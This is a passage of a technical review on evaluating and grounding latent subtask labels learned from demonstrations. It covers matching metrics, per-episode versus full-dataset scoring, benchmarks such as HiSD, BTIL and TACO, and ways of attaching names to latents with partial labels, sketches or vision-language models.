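On one view, subtasks are facts about the demonstrator's planning. If one person fetches a cup to wash it and another fetches it to get a drink, their subtasks differ even if their hands move identically. The difference would show if each were offered a clean cup, because only the thirsty one would have a reason to take it. Scripted experts fit this view by construction, and the Tower of Hanoi result is some evidence that it holds for people.

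The other view treats subtasks as descriptions that someone chooses for a purpose. A repair manual needs finer steps than a work schedule, and neither way of dividing the job is more real than the other. The event studies fit this view well, since people divided the same film into an average of 4.6 or 12.0 segments depending on what they were asked to do.

Each view has trouble with something the other handles easily. Plans have levels, so a person walking to the shop may be getting ingredients and also cooking dinner, and nothing in the plan determines which of these x should stand for. On the other hand, a description can be useful without being true. A coach who says that a player is going for the near box is making a prediction, which may turn out wrong if the player walks past it.

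The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The user's purpose can set the level of detail, and the demonstrator's plan then determines which label is correct at that level. This approach works for Movers, where the coach needs to know about boxes and the players choose between them. It fails for the Hopper, unless its network turns out to have something like a plan, and for a person who acts from habit at the level the user cares about.

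Intervening during play may be a better way to check reference labels than hiring a second annotator. For example, if a player reports "near box", the experimenter can block the way to the far box. A player who really is going for the near box should carry on as before.

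## Scoring learned labels against reference labels

When every step of a demonstration has both a learned latent value and a reference label, a researcher can count how often each value occurs with each label. But a value such as "2" doesn't identify a subtask, so most scores need a matching, a rule that pairs latent values with reference labels such as "go to the green landmark". Changing the matching can double the same learner's score.

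### Pairing values with subtasks

Suppose 100 steps divide among three subtasks and three latent values like this:

| Subtask | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 25 | 4 | 30 |

Frame accuracy is the share of steps whose latent value is matched to the correct subtask. (Video researchers call it mean over frames, where each frame is one step.) Matching the values in order, 1 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C, gives 36 + 3 + 4 = 43%. Labeling every step A would give 40%, so the latent looks almost useless. Matching 2 to C and 3 to B instead gives 36 + 25 + 24 = 85%, because the learner grouped the steps well and only numbered two of the groups differently.

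Three values allow six pairings, which a person can try by hand. Forty-four values, as in one of the Minecraft tests below, allow about 10⁵⁴. Hungarian matching finds the best pairing without trying them all. Ding, Sener and Yao (2022), in *Temporal Action Segmentation*, a survey of methods for dividing videos into actions, write the problem as

maximise Σ A(n,m) · I(n,m),

where I(n,m) is the number of steps with latent value n and label m, and A(n,m) is 1 for a chosen pair and 0 otherwise. No value or label may appear in two pairs. Picking the largest count first doesn't always work. If one subtask has 10 steps under value 1 and 9 under value 2, and another has 9 and 0, starting with the 10 leads to a total of 10, but the best pairing reaches 18.

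Intersection over union (IoU) requires the same matching. For each pair, it divides the number of steps that have both the value and the label by the number that have either. For subtask A this is 36 / (40 + 40 − 36) = 0.82. The other two pairs score 0.71 and 0.67, so the mean IoU is 0.73. Each subtask counts equally in the mean, regardless of how many steps it has.

Two other scores avoid matching altogether. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much the latent x reveals about the reference label y:

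NMI = I(x;y) / ½[H(x) + H(y)].

Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. NMI is 0 if the learned and reference labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the example, I is 0.58 nats and both entropies are 1.09 nats, so NMI is 0.53. Some researchers divide by a different average of the two entropies, which changes NMI when the entropies are unequal.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of steps. The 100 steps form 4,950 pairs, and in 1,220 of them the two steps share both a latent value and a subtask. Shuffling the latent values at random would leave 550 such pairs on average, and perfect agreement would give 1,650. The index is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

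ARI = (1,220 − 550) / (1,650 − 550) = 0.61.

| Score | Needs a matching? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | Yes | 43% as numbered, 85% matched |
| Mean IoU | Yes | 0.31 as numbered, 0.73 matched |
| Segment F1 | Yes | Depends on the order of the steps |
| Normalized mutual information | No | 0.53 |
| Adjusted Rand index | No | 0.61 |

Renumbering the latent values doesn't change NMI or ARI, so both are convenient for comparing partitions. They are less useful for grounding, because a reader can't tell from an ARI of 0.61 which value stands for B.

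### Counting segments instead of steps

A latent can be correct on most steps and still break a subtask into fragments. Suppose the expert spends 40 steps going to red, and the latent has the correct value except on every fifth step. Frame accuracy is 80%, but the labels show eight short trips to red instead of one long one.

Segment F1 is meant to catch this. Ding and colleagues count a learned segment as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a reference segment exceeds a threshold, usually 10%, 25% or 50%. If several learned segments qualify for the same reference segment, only one counts as correct and the rest are errors. F1 then combines precision and recall. In the example, each four-step fragment has an IoU of 4/40, or exactly 10%, so none passes even the lowest threshold and the trip to red counts as missed.

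*Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (Xu and Gould, 2024) uses the same name for a more lenient rule, under which a reference segment counts as found if more than half of its frames have the right label. The interrupted trip to red would count as found, although the extra fragments could still lower precision. "F1 at 50%" may therefore refer to different measures in different papers.

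### One matching per episode or one for the whole dataset

Latent values can be matched to subtasks separately for each episode (one demonstration) or once for all episodes. Suppose two episodes each have 50 steps of going to red and 50 of going to blue. In the first, the latent is 1 for red and 2 for blue. In the second, it is 2 for red and 1 for blue. Matching each episode separately gives both a perfect score. A single matching for both is wrong on half the steps, whichever value it assigns to red, so the score is 50%, the same as random guessing.

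This can happen when the latent consistently encodes something other than the destination. If value 1 means "the first stop" and value 2 "the second stop", and the expert sometimes starts with red and sometimes with blue, the numbering will appear to flip between episodes. Per-episode matching would then score the latent as if it encoded the destination, when it encodes only the order. Averaging per-episode NMI or ARI has the same weakness. Both would be 1 within each episode but approximately 0 when calculated over a red-first and a blue-first episode together.

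Frame accuracy is never lower with per-episode matching than with full-dataset matching, since each episode could use the full-dataset pairing. Per-episode matching also raises the accuracy of a meaningless latent. Suppose there are two subtasks and the latent is a coin flip at every step. The better of the two pairings is right on 62% of steps, on average, in a ten-step episode, but on only 51% in a dataset of 1,000 steps. A latent that keeps its value for long stretches gains even more from per-episode matching, because each episode contains fewer independent latent values.

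Per-episode matching is still reasonable for a method that divides each recording separately, where a latent value need not mean the same thing in different recordings. Grounding requires each value to keep the same meaning across recordings, so the full-dataset score is the relevant one.

Researchers who divide videos into actions ran into this problem early. In *Temporal Action Segmentation with High-level Complex Activity Labels*, Ding and Yao (2021) distinguish evaluation on one video, on all videos of one activity (such as making coffee), and on the whole dataset. A model evaluated on single videos only has to tell actions apart within each video. At the activity level, it must also recognise the same action in different videos of that activity. At the dataset level, it must recognise the same action across activities, such as "pour milk" when making either coffee or cereal. Ding and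 Yao warn that results at different levels are not directly comparable.

Later papers report much higher accuracy for the same method when learned labels are matched to reference labels separately for each video. *TAEC* (Lin, Kukleva and colleagues, 2023) reports frame accuracy on Breakfast, a collection of kitchen videos, of 64.3% with a matching for each video and 50.3% with one for each activity. On 50 Salads, with 19 kinds of action, Xu and Gould report 64.3% with per-video matching and 46.2% with one matching for the full dataset. *FIS-OT* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.7% and 44.9% on the same videos. In these published figures, the newer method is more accurate than Xu and Gould's with per-video matching but less accurate with full-dataset matching.

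The gap between per-video and full-dataset scores is sometimes small. On Desktop Assembly, a set of videos of people performing 22 actions in a fixed order, Xu and Gould report 73.4% with per-video matching and 70.4% with full-dataset matching. When the order never changes, a latent that encodes only "fifth step" will match the fifth action in every video. Full-dataset matching is therefore a weak test of whether latents represent subtasks unless the demonstrators vary the order of their subtasks.

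### The HiSD benchmark

The clearest recent evidence on matching scope comes from *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, which scores three methods under both kinds of matching. Its own method, HiSD, works from images alone and does not use the recorded actions. A pretrained network or a standard compression method turns each frame into a list of numbers, and HiSD learns K prototypes in the same form, one for each skill. It then uses Xu and Gould's segmenter to assign frames to skills by minimising

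⟨C,Γ⟩ + α · R(Γ) + λ · KL(skill use ‖ target).

Γ holds the strength of each frame's assignment to each skill, and C holds the visual mismatch between them. R adds a penalty when frames close together in time go to different skills, which stops the labels from switching rapidly back and forth. The last term pulls the overall use of skills toward a target, typically equal use, without requiring every skill to appear in every episode. Each frame then takes the skill with the strongest assignment.

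A second stage treats each run of identical labels as one symbol and uses a grammar program called Sequitur to find repeated sequences. If "collect wood, make workbench" recurs, Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol. Errors from the first stage carry over because Sequitur treats two sequences that differ by one wrong label as unrelated. The label scores below depend only on the first stage.

The researchers used the Minecraft recordings described earlier and four tasks in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In Craftax, a planning program produced 500 demonstrations of each task:

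- **Wood and stone.** Collect each material twice, in any order (two skills).
- **Stone pickaxe, fixed order.** Gather materials and make tools, always in the same sequence (five skills).
- **Stone pickaxe, varied order.** The same, with changes in the sequence.
- **Mixed.** Pursue one of six goals, each requiring its own sequence drawn from five skills.

The competing methods were CompILE, which predicts segments one after another, and OMPN, which learns a hierarchy of subtasks. All three methods received the maximum number of skills, but CompILE and OMPN also received the recorded actions and the true order of the subtasks. In addition, CompILE received the number of segments in each demonstration, and OMPN received the depth of the hierarchy. The true order removes much of the labelling problem, because a method then mostly has to find where one subtask ends and the next begins.

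The experimental set-up favoured HiSD. The researchers tuned it with an extensive automated search but searched fewer settings for CompILE and OMPN, which were slow to train. In Minecraft, they chose the settings for CompILE and OMPN by hand. Both methods also needed a fixed list of actions, so the researchers converted Minecraft's keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 separate actions. This set-up may partly explain the two methods' low Minecraft scores.

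The table below shows segment F1 averaged over five training runs. The first figure in each cell uses a separate matching for each episode, and the second uses a single matching for the full dataset.

| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 88% / 74% | 96% / 91% | 100% / 94% |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 83% / 82% | 65% / 56% | 72% / 67% |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 79% / 74% | 57% / 44% | 56% / 52% |
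| Mixed | 81% / 47% | 77% / 36% | 81% / 39% |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 55% / 18% | 29% / 7% | 18% / 4% |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 64% / 53% | 28% / 15% | 14% / 11% |

On the mixed task, CompILE scores 81% with per-episode matching, tied with HiSD. Its score falls to 39% with full-dataset matching, which requires each value to keep its meaning across episodes. HiSD is then eight points ahead, though the 95% intervals (±8 for HiSD and ±6 for CompILE) overlap.

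Per-episode matching is especially lenient on the mixed task because the episodes average only 15 steps, and the shortest has three. In a three-step episode with three subtasks, any latent that takes a new value at every step scores 100%. CompILE's frame accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, a much smaller drop than in its F1. The drop was probably smaller because collecting wood takes up so many of the steps. A latent value that correctly covers wood keeps frame accuracy high, even if the short crafting subtasks have no consistent value.

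HiSD's drop from 55% to 18% in Minecraft probably has a different cause, since the 44 labels separate logs by species. If one latent value means "chop wood", per-episode matching can pair it with oak in one episode and birch in the next, but full-dataset matching can pair it with only one species. With the 14 broader skills, the drop is only 11 points. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from labels that were finer than HiSD's groups, not from values that changed meaning at random.

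The stone-pickaxe task with varied order is better evidence for HiSD than the one with a fixed order, despite the lower score. A latent that only tracked the stage of the task could do well when the order never changed but would do worse when it varied. HiSD still reached 74% on the varied-order task with a single matching and no subtask labels in training.

The choice of score can also change which method ranks higher. With 44 Minecraft skills and per-episode matching, OMPN had higher frame accuracy than HiSD (54% vs. 38%) but lower segment F1 (29% vs. 55%).

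### How close a boundary has to be

Some studies score only the boundaries between labels, which are the steps at which the latent changes. Few learned boundaries fall on the same step as the reference, so researchers allow a tolerance. According to *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, the studies that introduced CompILE and OMPN allowed one step on either side. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) allows four. It reports 93.7% accuracy on recordings of a simulated kitchen robot, but this figure is for a component that decides when a skill should end, not for the learned skill labels.

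The same tolerance is more lenient in shorter episodes. Allowing four steps on either side of a reference boundary gives a nine-step window, which covers 60% of an average episode in the mixed Craftax task, so a boundary placed at random would often land inside it. A three-step window covers 20%. Minecraft episodes average 786 steps, so even the nine-step window covers only about 1% of one.

The uncertainty of the reference is a sensible guide to the tolerance. If two annotators usually mark the same change three steps apart, a one-step tolerance demands more precision than the reference has. The researcher should choose the tolerance before seeing any scores. Each reference boundary should also count only once, because otherwise a learner that changes value at every step would get credit for three correct boundaries around each reference boundary under a one-step tolerance.

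Even a perfect boundary score says little about labels, as LOVE's well-placed but location-based skills showed.

### More latent values than subtasks, or fewer

When the number of latent values differs from the number of subtasks, one-to-one matching leaves some values or subtasks unmatched. Ding and colleagues note that researchers usually treat leftover latent values as background, meaning steps outside any subtask. Every step with a leftover value then counts as an error unless it really is background.

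Matching each subtask to only one value can penalise a harmless difference. Suppose the learner in the example used a fourth value to split the 36 correct steps of subtask A evenly, 18 for approaching from the left and 18 from the right. Only one of these values can match A, so accuracy falls from 85% to 67%, though a reader who knew what the values meant could still identify the subtask as well as before.

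Many-to-one matching pairs each latent value with its most common subtask, so several values can share a subtask. This brings the score back to 85%. *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (2025) uses this rule for a robot's camera images, where a learner may split one kind of surface into several clusters. It computes the pairing once for a whole video and keeps it fixed, so a cluster can't be matched to different surfaces in different frames.

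Extra latent values can raise many-to-one accuracy but never lower it. If each of the 100 steps had its own value, each value would be matched to the subtask of its step, and accuracy would be 100%. NMI partly shares this weakness, since it would be 0.38 even though the latent never repeats a value. ARI would be 0, because no two steps share a value. Papers that report a many-to-one score should therefore also report the number of values in use and the one-to-one score, and preferably test the pairing on held-out episodes. A value that appears only once in the episodes used for pairing then doesn't help on the held-out ones.

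The opposite problem arises when one learned segment covers two subtasks. *EgoActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for describing actions in first-person video, lets one predicted description match several reference actions, so the description gets credit for each action it covers correctly. A separate one-to-one F1 score penalises the prediction for merging the actions. Reporting both scores seems right for subtasks too, because a latent that covers "fetch the cup and wash it" is partly informative, but a robot partner can't use it to determine when the fetching stops.

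The HiSD researchers also varied K on the fixed-order pickaxe task, which has five skills. The mean IoU, averaged over both scopes, was 0.40 with three or four values, 0.78 with five, 0.47 with six and 0.76 with seven. In several rows of that experiment, the frame accuracy listed as per-episode is lower than the full-dataset figure, which is impossible, so the researchers probably swapped the two columns, which would not affect the average. Each setting had only one training run, so the dip at six could be chance. The scoring could also explain part of the dip, because with six values and five skills, at least one value goes unmatched even if it only splits a subtask in two.

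### Subtasks that are rare or short

Frame accuracy weights each subtask by its length. If going to the door takes 95 steps and unlocking it takes five, a latent that never changes scores 95%. Its mean IoU is 0.48, because mean IoU weights the two subtasks equally and unlocking scores zero.

Differences of this kind are common in real recordings. Ding and colleagues found that "fry pancake" takes up 639 times as many frames as "take butter" in the Breakfast videos. An assistant that has to recognize when to pass the butter could fail at that task and still lose almost no frame accuracy.

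*Hierarchical Vector Quantization for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (Spurio, Bahrami and colleagues, 2024) argues that frame accuracy also favours methods biased toward long segments. It proposes measuring this bias as the distance between the distributions of learned and reference segment lengths. On Breakfast, Xu and Gould's method had the highest frame accuracy in the paper's comparison (56.1%) but also the largest distance (94.9). Spurio and colleagues' own method had an accuracy of 54.4% and a distance of 82.5, and it missed fewer segments. A large distance is a good warning sign, but a learner could reproduce the lengths perfectly and still put every segment in the wrong place. Recall for each subtask is more direct, because it shows whether the learner ever found the unlocking.

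### A protocol for scoring labels

As in earlier work on unsupervised video segmentation, Xu and Gould train and test on the same videos, and they match latent values to labels using the same labels they then score against. This raises the score only slightly when there are three subtasks and thousands of steps. It can raise the score more when there are 44 skills, some of them rare, because a few accidental overlaps may decide which value gets which label. The following procedure avoids this problem and records what a reader needs to judge the result.

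1. **Fix the matching on one set of episodes.** Run Hungarian matching once, over all the episodes in that set, and write down the pairing. Decide in advance which reference labels, scores and boundary tolerance to use. Any choice between training runs or settings that relies on reference labels belongs in this set too.

2. **Score on other episodes.** Apply the pairing unchanged to episodes that the learner did not train on. They should include subtasks in different orders, or a latent that tracks the stage of the task may pass. For a team, each member's values need their own pairing with the named subtasks, and the report should add how often all the members' labels are right at the same step. If per-episode scores are useful for comparison with older work, they should appear separately and under that name.

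3. **Report the chance level.** One baseline is to give every step the most common subtask, which scored 40% in the example. Another is to pair each episode's latent values with the reference labels of a different episode, then repeat the whole procedure, including the matching. This keeps the lengths of the latent's segments but breaks their connection to what the expert was doing. It is a fairer baseline than random values at every step, which almost any learner with persistent latents would beat.

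4. **Publish the full confusion table.** In the example, 15 of the 100 steps are wrong after matching, and seven of those are confusions between B and C. Someone who only needs to tell A from everything else can see from the table that the labels are right 92% of the time for that purpose. The table also shows unused values, merged subtasks and splits, which a single score can hide. It should contain counts, not only percentages, so that a rare subtask with three steps is recognisable as such.

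5. **Show the spread over seeds.** A seed sets the random starting point of a training run, and each run needs its own matching. On the fixed-order pickaxe task, CompILE's full-dataset F1 was 67% with a 95% interval of ±20 points over five runs, so a single run could have looked excellent or poor. Xu and Gould's main results come from one run each. When Peng and colleagues ran that method again on Desktop Assembly, frame accuracy with full-dataset matching was 56.3%, not the published 70.4%. The per-video figure fell much less, from 73.4% to 68.5%.

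## Attaching latents to named subtasks with labels and other information

A few labelled steps are enough to name a latent's values if the latent already groups the steps correctly. Otherwise, the labels have to influence training, because naming the values afterwards doesn't correct the grouping.

### Labels inside the training loop

With partial supervision, the E-step infers latent sequences only for the unlabelled demonstrations. The labelled demonstrations keep their given latent sequences in every cycle, and the M-step fits π and ζ to both sets together.

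Labels can distinguish between numberings of the latent values that fit unlabelled demonstrations equally well. Renumbering only reorders the terms in the sum that gives an unlabelled demonstration's probability, but for a labelled demonstration, only the term for the labelled sequence remains. For example, suppose the agent moves left twice to reach red and then right toward blue, and an annotator labels these steps 1, 1, 2. The moves and labels together have a probability of 0.25 under the model in which the agent moves left when the latent value is 1, and zero under the model with the two values swapped.

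Labels can exclude wrong partitions in the same way. For a single walk along the corridor, every q between 0 and 1 fitted equally well. If someone labels a walk to the right as goal 1, the walk and its labels together have probability ½q, which is highest at q = 1. The labels therefore also count against the unused latent, the model with q = ½. For the double walk, the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 have zero probability under the exchanged latent.

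Training may still miss the best-fitting model. Suppose ten demonstrations contain the same three moves and only one has the labels 1, 1, 2, but the policies happen to start with value 2 favouring left. The learner labels the other nine 2, 2, 1. The counts over all ten then give π(left|1) = 2/11 and π(left|2) = 18/19, so the next E-step infers 2, 2, 1 again. The labelled demonstration remains an exception, with a probability of 0.00004 instead of 0.25. Fitting the policies to the labelled demonstration first avoids this, because the learner then infers 1, 1, 2 for the other nine. Starting from evenly split guesses also helps, because the first M-step then gives π(left|1) = 0.71 and π(left|2) = 0.62, a small difference in the right direction that later cycles can increase.

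If an annotator labels only some subtasks, the learner can still number the rest in any order. For example, labeling only the steps toward red leaves green and blue interchangeable. Labeling two of the three subtasks determines the third by elimination, provided K is correct. A flexible network can also match the labels where they exist and group the steps differently elsewhere, so spreading a fixed number of labels over many situations is better than labeling one situation thoroughly.

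A wrong label does lasting harm because the learner never revises it. The E-step could instead treat labels as evidence. If annotators are right 90% of the time and there are three subtasks, it could multiply the score of the labelled value by 0.9 and each of the other two scores by 0.05. Strong evidence from the movements could then outweigh a wrong label.

### BTIL and the share of labelled demonstrations

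BTIL, the 2022 algorithm of Seo and Unhelkar, is an early example of this approach for teams. It is Bayesian, so it begins with a prior distribution over policies and updates it with the data. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a stock of imaginary counts, u, for each action. The demonstrations add real ones:

w(s,x,a) = u + expected number of times the member took action a in state s while pursuing x.

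Each step in a labelled demonstration adds 1 to the count for its labelled subtask. For an unlabelled demonstration, BTIL divides each step among the latent values according to their current probabilities. Suppose the labelled games contain three leftward moves from one square under "near box", and an unlabelled game contains a fourth, with a 0.7 probability that the player was going for that box. The count for left is then 3.7. Adding u = 1.2, the setting for Movers, to each action's count gives a w of 4.9 for left and 1.2 for each of the other five actions. BTIL then takes the most probable policy, (w − 1)/Σ(w − 1), which gives left a probability of 80%.

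The algorithm keeps separate counts for switches between subtasks. It alternates between updating both sets of counts and recomputing the probabilities of the unlabelled latents with forward and backward passes like those of Baum-Welch.

In the first experiment, Seo and Unhelkar trained BTIL on 200 demonstrations of each task by simulated pairs, with labels for 20 of them. They also trained it on those 20 alone. They measured the divergence between the learned and true policies and the share of steps assigned the wrong intent.

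| Member | Policy divergence, 20 labelled | With 180 unlabelled added | Intent errors, 20 labelled | With 180 unlabelled added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers, Alice | 0.07 | 0.04 | 31% | 30% |
| Movers, Rob | 0.07 | 0.04 | 35% | 33% |
| Cleanup, Alice | 0.20 | 0.05 | 54% | 42% |
| Cleanup, Rob | 0.19 | 0.04 | 48% | 36% |

The unlabelled demonstrations brought every policy much closer to the true one, but in Movers they hardly improved the inferred intents. Knowing when members change their intents helped more. With the true switching rule, even a policy that chose actions at random gave a 29% error rate for Alice's intents in Movers, compared with 72% without the rule. BTIL with the rule and all 200 demonstrations had a 15% error rate. Where someone can write down such a rule, it may help more than a large number of labels.

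The second experiment used the human players who had reported their destinations. Every version trained on the same games but with a different share of the labels.

| Training games with labels | Intent errors, Movers | Intent errors, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 30% |
| Half | 16% | 35% |
| A fifth | 20% | 42% |
| Random policy, for comparison | 72% | 77% |

A fifth of the training games is about nine in Movers and 13 in Cleanup, or roughly 130 answered prompts in each task. Labelling all the other games reduced the errors by only 6 points in Movers and 12 in Cleanup, so the first few labelled games seem to be the most valuable, but the experiment had no version without labels and so does not show how much they contributed. IDIL and DTIL later applied the same idea to neural networks, again with labels for a fifth of the demonstrations, and achieved accuracies well above chance.

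### Naming the latents after training

Naming the values of a trained latent takes much less work. Someone looks at a few steps with each value and names the value after the most common subtask among them. If 90% of the steps with value 2 are trips to green, a majority of five randomly chosen steps will be trips to green 99% of the time. The steps should come from different demonstrations, because neighbouring steps usually belong to the same subtask.

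Naming the latent values after training, using labelled examples, fully solves the problem when the values match the subtasks and only their labels are arbitrary. If two values split one subtask, they can share a name. When demonstrators differ enough for the data to determine the groups, naming is the only step left. Naming mistakes are easy to correct because no policy depends on the names, and if a subtask has no labelled examples, its value stays unnamed.

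Naming the latent's values cannot correct a wrong partition of the task. If one value covers two subtasks, a program that also reads the state could learn to tell them apart from a handful of labels. But the program would then be recognising the subtasks itself, and the low-level policy would still receive the same value for both. Naming can also make an unused latent more misleading, because it attaches sensible names to values that have no effect on the agent.

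### Evidence from latent actions

Research on latent-action learning, a related problem, has compared using the same labels during training with using them afterward. Latent-action learning starts from videos without recorded actions. One network takes two frames and produces a latent that should describe what the agent did between them. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the latent.

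Latent action learning works well when the agent causes most of the visible change. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to videos of four simulated robots. The latent could then reduce the prediction error by encoding the background, much as a subtask latent can improve imitation by encoding the direction of a tour.

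Nikulin and colleagues had 5,000 trajectories per robot and revealed the true actions for at most 128 of them, about 2.5%. The usual procedure trains the latent first and then uses the revealed actions to translate latents into movements. When the researchers also used these actions during training, by requiring a linear function of the latent to predict the action, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of the score that behavioural cloning achieves when every action is known. All the methods had the same action labels, so the labels helped more when they were also used to train the latent.

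A second result is a reason for caution when naming a latent after what can be read from it. Without labels, changes to the networks made the true actions eight times easier to read from the latent, but performance only doubled. The paper points out that being able to read the action shows that the latent contains it, but not that the latent contains nothing else.

With subtasks, as with actions, the unlabelled objective rewards whatever explains the data most easily, and a few labels can steer the learner towards something else. But there is no reason to expect that labelling 2.5% of the data is also the right amount for subtasks. An action is recorded and usually has a visible effect within a frame or two, whereas a subtask may have no visible effect for many steps. The latent actions were also long vectors, not a choice among K values. The IDIL and DTIL experiments do not compare labels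 used during training with labels used afterwards.

Labels from one robot may not help with another either. When the researchers trained the latent on three of the robots and used labels from the fourth, the result was no better than cloning the fourth robot's labelled trajectories from scratch.

### The order of subtasks without their timing

A policy sketch lists the subtasks in a demonstration in order, such as "black, green, yellow", but not when each begins. Each sketch takes a few words to write. *TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) uses sketches to learn a separate policy for each named subtask, including a probability of stopping.

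The sketch removes most of the possible labellings. In a 100-step demonstration with four subtasks, the learner only has to place three boundaries, which it can do in 156,849 ways instead of choosing among 4¹⁰⁰ sequences. TACO weighs all of these ways at once. Write b₁, b₂, … for the subtasks in the sketch and αₜ(l) for the total probability of being in the l-th one at step t, together with the expert's actions so far. Then

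αₜ(l) = π(aₜ|sₜ,b_l) · [αₜ₋₁(l−1) · stop(sₜ,b_{l−1}) + αₜ₋₁(l) · (1 − stop(sₜ,b_l))].

The agent is in subtask l either because it just finished the previous subtask or because it was already in l. Training raises α for the last subtask at the last step, so it improves the boundaries and the policies together.

The sketch "red, blue" allows only two labellings of the three moves left, left, right. Both assign the first move to red and the last to blue, so only the middle move is uncertain. The learner cannot swap the names or use one value for the whole demonstration, and Shiarlis and colleagues note that sketches also prevent rapid switching. If the order never changes, the labels could still track only the stage of the task. Sketches in different orders make this much less likely, because a single policy for red must then fit the steps toward red at every stage.

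Shiarlis and colleagues measured the share of steps assigned to the correct subtask in four tests: visiting coloured destinations, gathering and using materials, and entering a PIN with a simulated robot arm, once from joint positions and once from images. The table compares TACO with the better of two methods that place the boundaries first and learn the policies afterwards. The last column gives results for policies trained on the true boundaries.

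| Test | TACO | Boundaries first | True boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | 95.3% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Materials | 95.6% | 57.1% | 99.4% |
| PIN, joint positions | 99.8% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| PIN, images | 99.0% | 84.6% | 98.2% |

This is strong evidence that correct sketches can nearly replace exact boundaries, at least for simulated experts whose subtasks are as distinct as pressing different keys. With joint positions, the best boundaries-first method labelled 93% of steps correctly, but neither version completed any PIN.

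TACO depends heavily on the sketch. If a sketch omits a subtask, TACO has to assign that subtask's steps to a neighbouring one, and if it reverses two subtasks, each policy trains on the other's movements. TACO also has no ζ, so someone must supply a new sketch whenever the agent acts, and the method does not learn why an expert chooses one subtask over another.

*PLOTS* (Mu, Goel and Brunskill, 2019) used sketches to reproduce a single recording that showed observations but no actions. A subtask here is a fixed series of actions, and the learner benefits from recognising that a series is about to repeat. On a task based on first-aid instructions for CPR, the learner needed 319 attempts with the sketch, 286 without it, and 2,005 when it did not look for repetition. The version without a sketch was also slightly faster at playing a piano piece and building a raft. It could exploit repetition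 within a subtask, such as walking down three squares in a row. Finding repeated parts clearly speeds up learning, but the speed is not evidence of grounding, because a repeated part like those three steps is not a subtask that anyone named.

### Copying boundaries from one labelled example

The order of subtasks is more informative when one demonstration is also labelled with exact times. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of careful manual labelling at about $100 per hour of robot video. Its method, PhysExtend, copies the labels from one recording to others of the same task. It looks for boundaries that fall at similar points in the movement, produce segments of plausible length, and are near events such as the gripper closing. The computation costs a tiny fraction of a cent per hour.

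PhysExtend was tested on 100 tasks with the same order of skills in every recording. A segment counted as correct if it had the right skill and an IoU of at least 0.7. PhysExtend reached an F1 score of 71% with one labelled example and 79% with four. Cortex, an earlier copying method, reached 48.5% with one.

An error in the labelled example can be copied to every recording of that task. Wei and colleagues found that when the manually labelled examples of a task disagreed about its sequence, only 57% of the recordings they checked were labelled correctly throughout, compared with 81% when the examples agreed. Some of these disagreements reflected real differences in how people did the task. In a sweeping task, some recordings ended with the person putting the rubbish in a bin and others stopped earlier. The researchers did not copy labels for such tasks, so the method is least useful for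 tasks that demonstrators do in very different ways.

### Labels requested from the expert during training

An expert can also wait until the learner needs help. In the interactive method of Le and colleagues, the learner attempts the whole task and the expert first checks only whether it succeeded. If it failed, the expert names the right subtask at each point where the learner chose one. The expert then checks the learner's attempts at the subtasks in order, stopping at the first wrong choice of subtask, and supplies the correct actions only for an attempt that failed.

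Suppose a task has ten subtasks of ten steps each. Correcting every action takes 100 labels. Naming the subtasks takes ten, checking the attempts takes at most ten more, and correcting one failed subtask takes another ten, so the total is at most 30. Under either method, the expert must also check the outcome of every run. In a maze of 16 rooms, with subtasks such as "go to the room to the north", labeling by subtask approached 100% success in fewer than 1,000 episodes and took far less expert effort than correcting every action.

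The expert's answers tie the names to subtasks, but each answer identifies a good subtask for the learner's situation, which may not be the one the expert was pursuing in an earlier recording. If red and green are equally sensible next targets, the answer "red" is little evidence of what the expert did in the past. The method is therefore better suited to training an agent than to interpreting recordings.

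Wrong subtasks can also harm the training of the low-level policies. Le and colleagues report that in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a comparison method without an expert sometimes chose bad subgoals, and the resulting experience substantially slowed its learning. In their own method, the learner stops storing experience for the rest of the episode once its choice differs from the expert's. How well this works depends on how accurate the expert's answers are.

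### Segments named by vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, is now the cheapest source of subtask names. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a fully automated version, in which the model divides each recording into segments and names each segment with one of 18 permitted actions and the object involved. It treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as one subtask. *PDRVLA* (2026) reports automatic subtask labels for 20,101 hours of recordings, based on 4.4% of the frames.

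A fixed vocabulary solves the numbering problem because "pick" is the same word in every recording. It can also correct a partition if the model puts the segments in the right places. Researchers do not always check this thoroughly. In *ActMem* (2026), for example, people spot-checked the labels a model wrote for four real-robot tasks.

Wei and colleagues ran a larger test on 500 robot videos with 4,018 expert-reviewed segments. GPT-5.6-sol, the best general-purpose model they tried, scored 63 out of 100 for listing the right skills in the right order, but its F1 score for segments was only 21%. A segment counted as correct if it had the right skill and its overlap with the reference segment (IoU) was at least 0.7. The model cost $4.33 per hour of video. A smaller model that they trained on their own labels scored 77 and 34% on the same measures and cost about 8 cents per hour.

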